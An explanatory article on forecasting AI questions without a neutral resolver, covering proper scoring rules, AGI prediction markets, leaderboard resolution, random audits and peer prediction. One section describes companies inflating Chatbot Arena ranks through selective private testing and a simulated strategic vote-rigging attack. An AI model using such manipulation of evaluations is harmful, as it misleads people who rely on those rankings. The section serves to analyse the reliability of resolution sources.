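# Forecasting AI questions that no neutral party can settle: peer prediction, self-resolving markets and decentralized dispute resolution

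## Why some AI forecasts have no neutral judge

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets collect probabilities for future events. A user of Metaculus, a website that scores predictions, enters a number such as 30%. A trader on Polymarket or Kalshi, where people stake money on events, buys or sells a contract at a price. In both cases, the reward depends on somebody later establishing what happened. This is easy for an election or a month's inflation figure, but hard for many of the questions people most want to ask about artificial intelligence, and sometimes no disinterested person can do it.

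### What a forecasting question needs

A usable question has wording that leaves little room for argument, a deadline, and a resolver, meaning the person, body or procedure that declares the answer. The rules usually also name a resolution source, the publication or dataset that determines the answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to define their terms even if that seems pedantic, to prefer figures that a reliable public source publishes regularly, and to plan for that source ceasing publication. Authors may not reserve the right to resolve their own questions. The site's administrators resolve them, and they generally reject questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes' work.

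Metaculus's guidelines include a test that Metaculus credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event met the criteria. One question that Metaculus lists as failing is whether an AI will show a goal that its human creators did not give it. Even a clairvoyant who could read every log file from 2035 would still have to decide what counts as a goal. Metaculus recommends replacing a question like this with several narrower ones.

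### Scores and prices

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a payment. The obvious rule pays a forecaster the probability she gave to what happened, but this rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Someone who honestly reports 17% averages 0.72 under this rule, while someone who reports 5% averages 0.80.

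A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating her true probability. The log score, on which Metaculus builds all its scores, is one. It equals ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so it never rises above zero and a score nearer zero is better. With the same die, the honest 17% averages −0.45 and the 5% report −0.54. The general argument is short. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p, her expected score is

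q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The log score also penalizes overconfidence heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if she is wrong.

To do well under such a rule she needs no idea of what other forecasters will say. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 ways of paying for beliefs that nobody can check, and he is blunt that they are second best: wherever the truth is available, pay against the truth. (The guarantee assumes a forecaster who cares only about her average payment and not about risk.)

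Markets produce the same number through trading. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event 40% likely will pay 30 cents, since she expects to make 10 cents on each contract, and a trader who thinks it 20% likely will sell at that price. The price settles where supply and demand balance.

Whether that price is a probability is less obvious than it looks, and in 2004 the economist Charles Manski complained that nobody had shown it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model in which traders have logarithmic utility, so that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. A trader with wealth y and belief q, facing a price π, then buys

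y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, or sells them if the figure is negative. Take two traders with $100 each and beliefs of 0.2 and 0.4. At 30 cents one wants to sell about 48 contracts and the other wants to buy about 48, so 30 cents is the market price, and it is also the average belief. This holds in general for such traders as long as wealth and belief are unrelated; if they are related, richer traders' beliefs weigh more.

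Other attitudes to risk push the price away from the average belief, though typically by less than a percentage point when beliefs are moderately spread out. The gap is widest near zero and $1. But in Manski's own example, traders stake everything they own, and a price of 33 cents marks the 67th percentile of beliefs and may be far from the mean. For middling prices, it is fair to read 30 cents as a probability of roughly 30%, but that probability applies to the event the rules pay on, which in AI questions often differs from the event people care about.

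### Outcomes that nobody observes in time

If a company releases a model and an accident follows, no one can ever look up whether a six-month delay would have prevented it. Lehmann groups causal questions like this with very long-range forecasts, which will eventually have answers, but possibly after the people waiting for them have died.

One way to estimate a policy's effect is to run two markets, one on what happens if the policy goes ahead and one on what happens if it does not, and cancel the bets in the market whose condition is not met. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) explains why comparing the two markets can mislead. Predicted mortality might be higher with a health measure than without it, even though the measure works, because governments adopt it only when mortality is already high. A pair of markets on AI accidents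 with and without a strict testing law would have the same flaw if legislators pass such laws after accidents.

Nobody can collect a reward for a forecast after human extinction, and this distorts the incentive to report the risk honestly. In Lehmann's small-scale example, a manager asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to reward her after the quarter ends. If the firm fails, she isn't paid, so she considers only the case where it survives. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected payoff under the log score is (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0 whatever q is. An employee who thinks the risk is 20% and one who thinks it is 0.1% will both report zero. An expert whom a government asks about a global catastrophe has the same incentive.

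*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) calls questions without an observable answer "unanswerable". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) lists more topics that are hard to score objectively, including long-range scenarios and how well a given measure against a risk would work. These topics cover much of what a policymaker worried about AI would want to know.

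### Terms without an agreed meaning

In other cases, all the relevant facts are public and people still disagree about the answer. The standard example is "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which loosely means an AI system as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. The guide *Best practices for question writing* uses it to illustrate ambiguity.

Events in September 2026 confirmed what the guide said. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model qualified as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Brockman also pointed out that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. The benchmark's makers called the model meaningful progress but said they were not claiming it was AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says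 the AGI era is here* quotes them, along with the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, given what "general" means.

Both sides were talking about the same model and the same test result. They disagreed about what the word covers, so more evidence would not have settled the dispute. A resolver in this position has to pick a definition, and forecasters then have to predict that choice as well as the technology. The question writer can replace the word with something measurable, though *Types of specification problems in forecasting* warns that a substitute can drift away from the real question over the years, for instance when the organisation behind it changes its methods.

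### Sources with a stake in the answer

Some markets keep the term AGI and leave its definition to an AI company. One on Polymarket, which runs to the end of 2026, pays Yes if OpenAI or "an official representative" of the company announces the creation of AGI. The primary resolution source is official information from OpenAI, supplemented by a consensus of credible reporting. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, reproduces the full rule. In June 2026 Yes traded between 11.5 and 13 cents, on a total volume of about $78,000. The 2025 market had the same wording and a larger volume, $358,000, and Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows Yes trading at a tenth of a cent.

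Kalshi's market on the same company is titled "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" According to the rule shown in the wallet app Solflare, on a page of the same name, the market pays if OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI, with the "Outcome verified from OpenAI." Traders put the chance of an announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Metaculus asks authors to make a question's title match its resolution conditions, and Kalshi's title would not meet that standard. The Information correctly reported the prices on the two platforms as an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, although its headline was about when "we" will reach AGI.

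A second Kalshi market, on whether any company will announce AGI, is worded much more precisely. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the announcement must explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" do not count. The listed sources include the US securities regulator's filings database, about twenty news outlets and the company itself. Employees of those sources may not trade, nor may anyone with material non-public information.

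A reporter at Reuters can confirm only that the company made the claim, so the long list does not provide independence. The trading bans are meant to stop insiders from profiting by knowing the news early. They do not stop a company from making or withholding the announcement for its own reasons. Those reasons are likely to matter far more to the company than the bet. A $78,000 market is negligible to OpenAI, whereas a reputation for having built AGI first could be worth a great deal with customers and investors.

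Brockman's remarks show how much then depends on phrasing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Spyglass (2026), quoting the technology site The New Stack, reported that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and was asked whether this was a formal declaration. A company's president is surely an official representative, but it is much less clear that a personal belief voiced at a press briefing amounts to an announcement that the company has created AGI. Polymarket's rule doesn't distinguish the two, so someone who bought Yes at 12 cents in June was betting at least as much on Brockman's choice of words as on what Astra could do. Disputes on Polymarket can end in a vote of token holders.

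A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He too had an interest in the debate, since Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. This declaration was his second of the year, and TechSpot covered it under the headline *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The remark would not count under Kalshi's any-company rule as worded, because Huang was crediting another company's model.

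### A running example

The calculations from here on use one invented question: *By the end of 2028, will AI systems do most of the research work at a leading AI laboratory?* The deadline is clear, but the other terms are vague. "Most of the research work", for example, could mean most of the hours, experiments or ideas. The records that might settle the question belong to the laboratory, which has a stake in the answer.

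Suppose every forecaster initially gives a yes answer a probability of 0.3. Each then privately sees one encouraging or discouraging sign, such as a friend's account of how a laboratory's teams now work. The probability that a sign is encouraging is 0.5 if the true answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. Given the true answer, the forecasters' signs are independent of each other.

Economists call the private piece of evidence a signal. The common prior is the assumption that all forecasters would hold the same probabilities before seeing their signals, and that they know this. Here it covers the 0.5 and the 0.2 as well as the 0.3. The assumption is strong, since real people often disagree about base rates, but the result from Srinivasan and colleagues relies on it, as do many others in this field.

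Bayes' rule gives each forecaster's probability after seeing a sign:

- after an encouraging sign, (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.15 / 0.29 ≈ 0.52
- after a discouraging sign, (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.71 ≈ 0.21

The denominators show that, on average, 29% of forecasters will see an encouraging sign and 71% a discouraging one. Because the two results differ, an honest report reveals which sign the forecaster saw, which is the information a platform pays for.

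With a trustworthy resolver, the log score rewards a forecaster for reporting what she believes. If an encouraging sign raises her probability from 0.3 to 0.52, she expects a score of −0.69 if she reports 0.52 and −0.79 if she repeats 0.3. Without such a resolver, her payment has to depend on something else. If it depends on other people's reports, the forecasters are playing a game in which each one's best report depends on what the others report.

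Such a game is in equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The equilibrium is truthful if everyone reports honestly, and uninformative if everyone gives the same report whatever their evidence. Suppose a platform pays forecasters only for landing close to a colleague's number, and all of them say 0.3. A forecaster who sees an encouraging sign and raises her estimate to 0.52 would lose money by reporting it, so she also says 0.3, and the platform pays her without learning what she saw.

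Researchers and platforms have developed five main ways to pay forecasters on a question like this. The most conservative ties payment to a source that anyone can check, which means asking a narrower question. Peer prediction scores forecasters against one another's reports, using formulas designed to make honesty an equilibrium. A self-resolving market pays most of its traders according to the market's own final forecast. Blockchain-based platforms often put a disputed answer to a vote, in which voters risk losing money if they end up in the minority. A platform can also appoint a judge, such as a company, a panel of experts or an AI model, and agree in advance to accept the ruling.

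## Settling the question by a named source or an occasional check

The most conservative way to pay forecasters is to include some outside fact in the payment formula. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a forecaster's best policy whether the others are honest, lazy or colluding. Schemes that pay by comparing reports usually guarantee only that honesty is best if the others are honest too.

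A platform can use outside facts to settle questions even when it can't get an exact answer to every question soon. It can ask about a published measure in place of the thing it cares about, investigate a small random sample of its questions, or hold the money until the answer is known.

### Replacing the question with a published measure

For the question of which AI model is best, bettors have settled on a leaderboard. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating skill from paired contests. If two models have ratings a and b, the first should win a share of their contests equal to

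1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means 52%.

The rules of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* turn this table into a payout as follows:

1. At noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026, the resolver opens the text leaderboard and turns style control off. Style control is Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, so with the setting off a model keeps any votes it won by writing longer or prettier ones.
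2. The company whose model has the highest rank wins.
3. If models tie on rank, the higher Arena score wins, down to the unrounded values behind the displayed figure.
4. If even those are equal, the alphabet decides, which puts Google ahead of xAI.
5. If the site is down, the market stays open and the first check after its return counts. If the site has gone for good, Polymarket uses "another resolution source", which it does not name.

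Everything except the last step is close to mechanical, and traders can tell in advance how nearly any dispute would end. The details vary by contract. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves to No if the source site is permanently lost. In Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20?*, traders bet on models rather than companies, the list of names is fixed once the market opens, and every unlisted model counts as "Other". In an exact tie, "claude-opus-4-6" would beat "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" because the shorter name comes first.

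The style setting matters more. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces a 2025 contract that used the same leaderboard with its default setting, style control on. Two contracts with nearly the same title could therefore pay out on different companies, each correctly under its own rules.

Metaculus took on a harder word than "best". Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) replaces general intelligence with four tasks that a typical college-educated person could manage easily. A single system must:

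- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, reliably enough to meet the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone leaves it open;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
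- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms.

The community's forecast has changed a lot. The Decoder, a technology news site, once reported it as January 2026, about a year after the forecast was October 2042. In October 2025 the estimate was 17 October 2027. On 26 October 2026, seven weeks after Greg Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with about 1,800 forecasters and an estimate of 3 September 2027. The range around that estimate was 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so its lower end had already passed by a month. Some of those forecasts may be stale. Others may come from people who think a qualifying system already exists and are waiting for a demonstration or a ruling from Metaculus.

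Some evidence supports the second reading. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tasks as done by February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. However, he credited them to three different models (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), while the question requires one system, and his count does not bind Metaculus. It is also odd that the Atari game is the last task left, because *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rated the Turing test the hardest of the four, as the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. A laboratory has little commercial reason to teach its chatbot an Atari game from the 1980s, so the date may depend on whether anyone chooses to do it.

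The SAT condition has a different weakness, which is that only the developer knows how many SAT exams were in the training data. So even this careful list relies on an interested party for one of its facts.

A model could also pass all four without being general. The forum comment *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous* describes further training an existing model, such as GPT-5, on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and the game. That one network would then do everything on the list, and could even explain its answers as the question requires, while getting worse at unrelated tasks. Metaculus also has a stricter question on "general AI", with an estimate of November 2030. Traders in a tiny play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on this question being too weak as well.

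Other forecasts depend on this definition. Metaculus users expect about 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and that interval starts when a system completes the last of the four tasks. If the last task is the Atari game, a delay in completing it shortens the measured interval even if the pace of AI progress stays the same.

### Checking a few answers at random

A platform could answer some questions only at great expense. For example, an auditor with full access to a laboratory's records could estimate how much of its research AI systems do, but nobody would fund an audit for every question on a website. The platform can instead pick a few questions at random after the forecasts are in and pay only on those. In Lehmann's example, forecasters who predict which of ten scientific studies will replicate have reason to be honest about all ten as long as somebody might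 rerun any one of them.

The arithmetic is easiest with a proper scoring rule that never goes negative. Suppose a platform pays

$10 × (1 − (x − p)²),

where p is the forecaster's report and x is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. A forecaster who believes 0.52 and says so earns $7.70 after a yes and $7.30 after a no, or $7.50 on average. If she reports 0.3, she averages $7.02.

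If the platform checks only 5% of questions and pays nothing on the rest, the expected payment for every possible report falls by 95%, so 0.52 is still the best report. But the reward for honesty falls from 48 cents to about 2 cents. Multiplying the payment by 20 restores the reward to 48 cents, since 0.05 × 20 = 1.

| Scheme | Average pay for reporting 0.52 | Average pay for reporting 0.3 | Standard deviation of honest pay |
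|---|---|---|---|
| Every question checked | $7.50 | $7.02 | $0.20 |
| 5% checked, same scale | $0.38 | $0.35 | $1.64 |
| 5% checked, payment × 20 | $7.50 | $7.02 | $33 |
| Flat $7.50, adjusted × 20 if checked | $7.50 | $7.02 | $0.89 |

The scaling matters most for how much effort the forecaster makes. Before looking for a sign, she puts the probability at 0.3 and, under full checking, expects $7.90. If she looks first and then reports honestly, she expects $8.09, so she will spend up to 19 cents' worth of time looking. Under unscaled 5% checking, she will spend at most about one cent's worth, so in practice she won't look.

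The last column shows the drawback. With payments scaled up, she gets nothing 19 times out of 20 and about $150 the other time. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the average payment, but someone who dislikes risk has a reason to shade her report toward 50%, where the rule pays the same whichever way the question resolves.

Most of the variance comes from withholding her ordinary pay on unchecked questions. A platform can avoid this by paying everyone a flat $7.50 and, on a checked question, adding or subtracting 20 times the difference between the forecaster's score and $7.50. Our forecaster then receives $11.42 after a checked yes and $3.42 after a checked no. But a bolder forecaster who says 95% and is wrong on a checked question owes $123, which a website may find hard to collect.

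All this assumes that the lottery is unrelated to the answer. For AI questions it might not be, because laboratories control access to their records. Suppose a laboratory admits auditors twice as often when the true answer is yes. A forecaster who puts the probability of yes at 0.52 and earns nothing on unchecked questions should then give the yes case double weight and report (2 × 0.52) / (2 × 0.52 + 0.48), or about 0.68. The employee who reports no risk of bankruptcy is an extreme example, because her firm can pay her only if it stays solvent.

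### Why peer scoring can add to the cost of checking

When a platform can check some of its answers, say 5%, scoring the rest against colleagues' reports can be worse than paying a flat fee, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*.

Gao and colleagues' main example is students grading each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and grammar, which takes none. Length and grammar are poor guides to quality, but everyone who glances at them sees the same thing, so students can easily agree by grading on them. Gao and colleagues proved that for any scheme that pays students based only on their reports, without advance knowledge of how the evidence is distributed, there are situations in which every student would be better off if they all graded on the glance. The scheme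 cannot distinguish matching reports based on careful reading from those based on a glance.

They then added a teacher who grades some of the essays. In an invented example, careful reading costs a student $1 of effort. When the teacher checks, a careful grade earns $6 on average and a glance earns $1. If students get flat pay for unchecked essays, careful reading is worthwhile when the chance of a check, p, satisfies 5p ≥ 1, so the teacher has to grade at least 20% of the essays, whatever the other students do.

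Suppose instead that an unchecked grade earns $5 for matching a classmate's. Students who all glance always match and earn $5, while students who all read carefully match 80% of the time and earn $4. For careful reading to pay the whole class better than glancing, p must satisfy

6p + 4(1 − p) − 1 ≥ p + 5(1 − p),

which gives p ≥ 33%. To make one student read carefully while everyone else glances takes still more. If she would match the others half the time, the 4 on the left becomes 2.5 and p has to reach 47%. Peer scoring pays the class to stick to the glance, and the teacher has to outbid it.

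The theorem behind the example applies whenever the lazy arrangement is stable and would pay everyone more than honesty does if reading took no effort and there were no checks. Under natural conditions, that included every scheme of this type that Gao and colleagues knew of in 2016. They counted only how often the teacher has to grade and ignored what the scheme pays out, which is reasonable for marks or website points but less so for cash. With that reservation, it is hard to dispute the practical advice that a platform able to check some of its answers should consider paying a flat fee on the rest. Gao and colleagues had already run such a system in a large class for three years and reported that it worked well.

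None of this helps with a question that nobody can answer, however much they spend. For example, nobody can observe whether a delay would have prevented an accident, so even checking one in twenty such questions is impossible.

### Waiting for the answer

Some answers become available only years later. A laboratory's 2028 records, for example, might become public twenty years later in a lawsuit or a company history. Forecasting questions can stay open even longer than that. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI is due to close on 1 January 2200.

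In principle, delay works like random checking. If a forecaster discounts future money at 5% a year, $1 in twenty years is worth 38 cents to her today. The platform can compensate by multiplying the payment by 2.65, or by investing the money at 5% and handing over the proceeds. The delay doesn't change her best report. Nor does the chance that she dies or the platform closes in the meantime, unless that chance is related to the answer, as it plainly is for a question about an AI catastrophe. In practice, a long delay can make the payment too small to motivate much research. At 5%, a dollar payable in 2200 is worth about a fiftieth of a cent now.

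Markets have a further problem, because traders must put up money at the start. Suppose everyone knows that an event will not happen, but the market settles in three years and pays no interest on stakes. A No contract is certain to pay $1, but a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere will pay no more than 89 cents for it. The price of Yes can therefore stay at 11 cents with nobody willing to correct it. Small probabilities matter most for catastrophic risks, and a long-dated market that pays no interest cannot measure them.

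A question can also lose its value while forecasters wait for the answer. The newsletter Understanding AI traced the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once a standard test of language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the exam appeared in 2020, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the figure. A forecast of MMLU scores in 2030 would have seemed sensible in 2020 but would be uninformative now.

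### How companies can move the leaderboard

A named source is less reliable the more easily the people it ranks can manipulate it. In 2025, two groups of researchers tested Arena for this weakness.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited about 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models and found that Arena let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

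Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the table. Two different versions of a larger model came out at 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The uncertainty on each of the identical copies' scores was about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can discard the lower score gets to keep the noise that favours it. If that uncertainty corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. (The paper's own simulations are hard to use, since it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty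 in another.)

Companies can also train their models specifically to do well on Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists overfitting to the formats and subjects popular on Arena among the risks of relying on it, and Singh and colleagues measured the effect. When Arena data made up 70% of a model's training mix, its win rate on a benchmark built from Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on Arena, but their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's good faith.

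The other study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), simulated an attack by voters on a copy of the site's records, with 1.7 million votes on 129 models. Identifying the favoured model's anonymous answers and voting for those is slow, because any given model appears in only about 1% of contests, and gaining a single place can take more than 10,000 votes. But Arena fits all its ratings together, so a vote between two other models also slightly shifts the favoured model's rating. An attacker who recognises every model by its writing and votes strategically in every contest can gain places with hundreds of votes. In one demonstration, a small Microsoft model climbed 15 places.

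That result came from a simulation, and it involved climbing through the middle of the table, whereas the Polymarket contract pays on first place. Arena also had defences, including checks for bots and unusual voting patterns. Min and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in September 2024, before publishing.

In a December 2024 policy, Arena promised to sample models consistently. Singh and colleagues believe it did so partly because of their questions. Over the next three months, the researchers still saw single models from Google and OpenAI appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the figure for Reka, a small start-up, never passed 3.3%. They asked Arena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three.

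Polymarket went on using the leaderboard throughout 2026. The market on the best company at the end of the year had drawn only 89 traders and about $10,000 in volume, so here too a company has a far stronger motive to game the leaderboard for publicity than to win the bet. For traders, the gaming is one more thing to forecast, and whoever predicts it well deserves the money. But it misleads readers who take the price for an opinion about which model is best.

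### Perplexity as a yardstick

The same difficulty came up in late 2026 over a much more technical measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and researchers often quote the closely related "loss". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted the figure to inform shared safety standards, including common limits on how far companies go before they can monitor what they have built. Perplexity seems like an ideal resolution source because it is a single number with a long history and does not depend on voters who could be bribed.

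Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. He argued that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers can also change the measured loss through their choices about training and evaluation format. He added that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

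His evidence for the first objection comes largely from OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures, which set loss against Anthropic's version of a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

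Three models with nearly the same loss differ by 22 points in capability, and the model with the lowest loss ranks third of the four in capability. Faisal notes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable.

Outside analysts found the same gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A 2023 forecast that loss would stay flat until late 2025 would have scored well, but anyone who took it to mean that AI would not improve much would have been badly wrong. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among openly available reasoning models, capability at a constant perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% interval: 35%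 to 75%), so perplexity does reflect some of the improvement. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity misses at least half the picture but still wants every company to publish it.

Loss may not be a neutral measure, because each company computes it with its own code on its own data. Outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels, and they cannot recompute either curve. A forecasting question on OpenAI's perplexity in 2028 could be precise to three decimal places, but settling it would still depend on trusting the figure OpenAI reported. Kaplan's alternative is a set of several measures, with independent auditors inside the companies to verify the figures.

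### A clean answer to a different question

Suppose a platform gives up on the running example and asks whether a public index of AI research ability will pass a certain level by the end of 2028. One forecaster puts that at 80%. She also thinks that if the index passes the level, there is a 50% chance that AI systems are doing most of the research at a leading laboratory, and a 10% chance if it does not. Her answer to the original question is

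0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

A colleague agrees on the 80% but is more sceptical about what the index shows, so he puts the other two figures at 30% and 5%. His answer to the original question is 0.25.

The platform will give the two of them the same score, however the index turns out. It scores only the 80% and collects no evidence about the other figures, which are all they disagree on. It could ask for those figures too, but to score them it would have to find out whether AI systems were doing most of the research, and the index was meant to make that unnecessary.

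## Paying forecasters for agreeing with each other on one question

Peer prediction keeps the original question and uses other people's reports in place of the missing answer. If AI systems really do most of a laboratory's research, several outsiders are likely to come across signs of it, so one forecaster's evidence helps to predict another's. In the running example, a forecaster with an encouraging sign puts the chance that a given colleague has one too at

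0.517 × 0.5 + 0.483 × 0.2 ≈ 0.355.

A forecaster with a discouraging sign puts it at 0.263. The platform may never learn the answer, but it sees the colleague's report and can use the gap between 0.355 and 0.263 to reward honesty.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose forecasters report only their sign, "encouraging" or "discouraging". The platform loses no information, since it can combine honest reports itself. For instance, two encouraging signs raise the probability of yes from 0.3 to 0.73.

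### Why paying for a match fails

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two people whenever their reports match. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. The game was a cheap way to label images for AI research, but it discourages players from using their expertise. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know which kind it is.

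The running example has the same flaw. Suppose a match pays $1. A forecaster with an encouraging sign expects 35.5 cents if she reports it and 64.5 cents if she says "discouraging", so she lies. A forecaster with a discouraging sign has no reason to lie, so everyone reports "discouraging". *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so if she is paid for agreement, she will keep her complaint to herself.

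The platform can fix this by paying more for a match on a rarer report. It divides the $1 by the frequency of the matching sign, which is 0.29 for encouraging and 0.71 for discouraging. A match on "encouraging" then pays $3.45, and a match on "discouraging" pays $1.41.

| Sign she saw | Expected pay for "encouraging" | Expected pay for "discouraging" |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 0.355 / 0.29 = $1.22 | 0.645 / 0.71 = $0.91 |
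| Discouraging | 0.263 / 0.29 = $0.91 | 0.737 / 0.71 = $1.04 |

Honesty now pays best in both rows, provided the colleague is honest. A forecaster who hasn't looked for a sign expects $1 whichever report she makes. Once she sees a sign, her colleague is more likely than usual to have seen the same one, so she expects more than $1 for reporting honestly and less than $1 for making the other report. With two possible reports, this works whenever forecasters' signs are positively correlated.

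### Scoring a report as a prediction

Miller and colleagues found a more general solution, which also covers questions with more than two possible reports. It has three steps:

1. The platform picks another forecaster as the reference forecaster.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to turn the first forecaster's report into probabilities for what the reference forecaster will report.
3. It scores those probabilities against the reference forecaster's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

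In the running example, the platform treats a report of "encouraging" as a 35.5% forecast that the reference forecaster will also say "encouraging", and a report of "discouraging" as a 26.3% forecast. Under the log score, a forecaster with an encouraging sign expects a score of −0.651 if she is honest and −0.671 if she lies. With a discouraging sign, she expects −0.577 if she is honest and −0.596 if she lies.

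The proof that honesty is an equilibrium is short. Suppose the reference forecaster is honest. The platform can observe his report, so a proper scoring rule pays the first forecaster most, on average, when it uses her true probabilities for that report. The platform calculates those probabilities correctly only if she reports the sign she saw. She doesn't need to calculate anything herself, as long as she trusts the platform to do it.

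The method can also be applied to language models instead of human forecasters. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on difficult tasks that often lack strong supervision.

The rewards for honesty in the example are only about 0.02 of a point. As with random checks, the platform can scale up the payments, but it may have to scale them up a lot. Looking for a sign raises a forecaster's expected score from −0.604 to −0.598, so the platform would have to pay about $170 a point to make research that costs a dollar worthwhile.

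Miller and colleagues suggest the same remedy for conflicts of interest. Suppose a laboratory employee has seen a discouraging sign but would gain $100 by reporting an encouraging one. To outweigh that gain, the platform must pay about $5,200 a point, and her payment for an honest report would then vary by over $5,000 depending on what a single colleague reported. Averaging her score over many reference forecasters would reduce that variation, but some risk would remain because the signs they see all depend on the same unknown answer.

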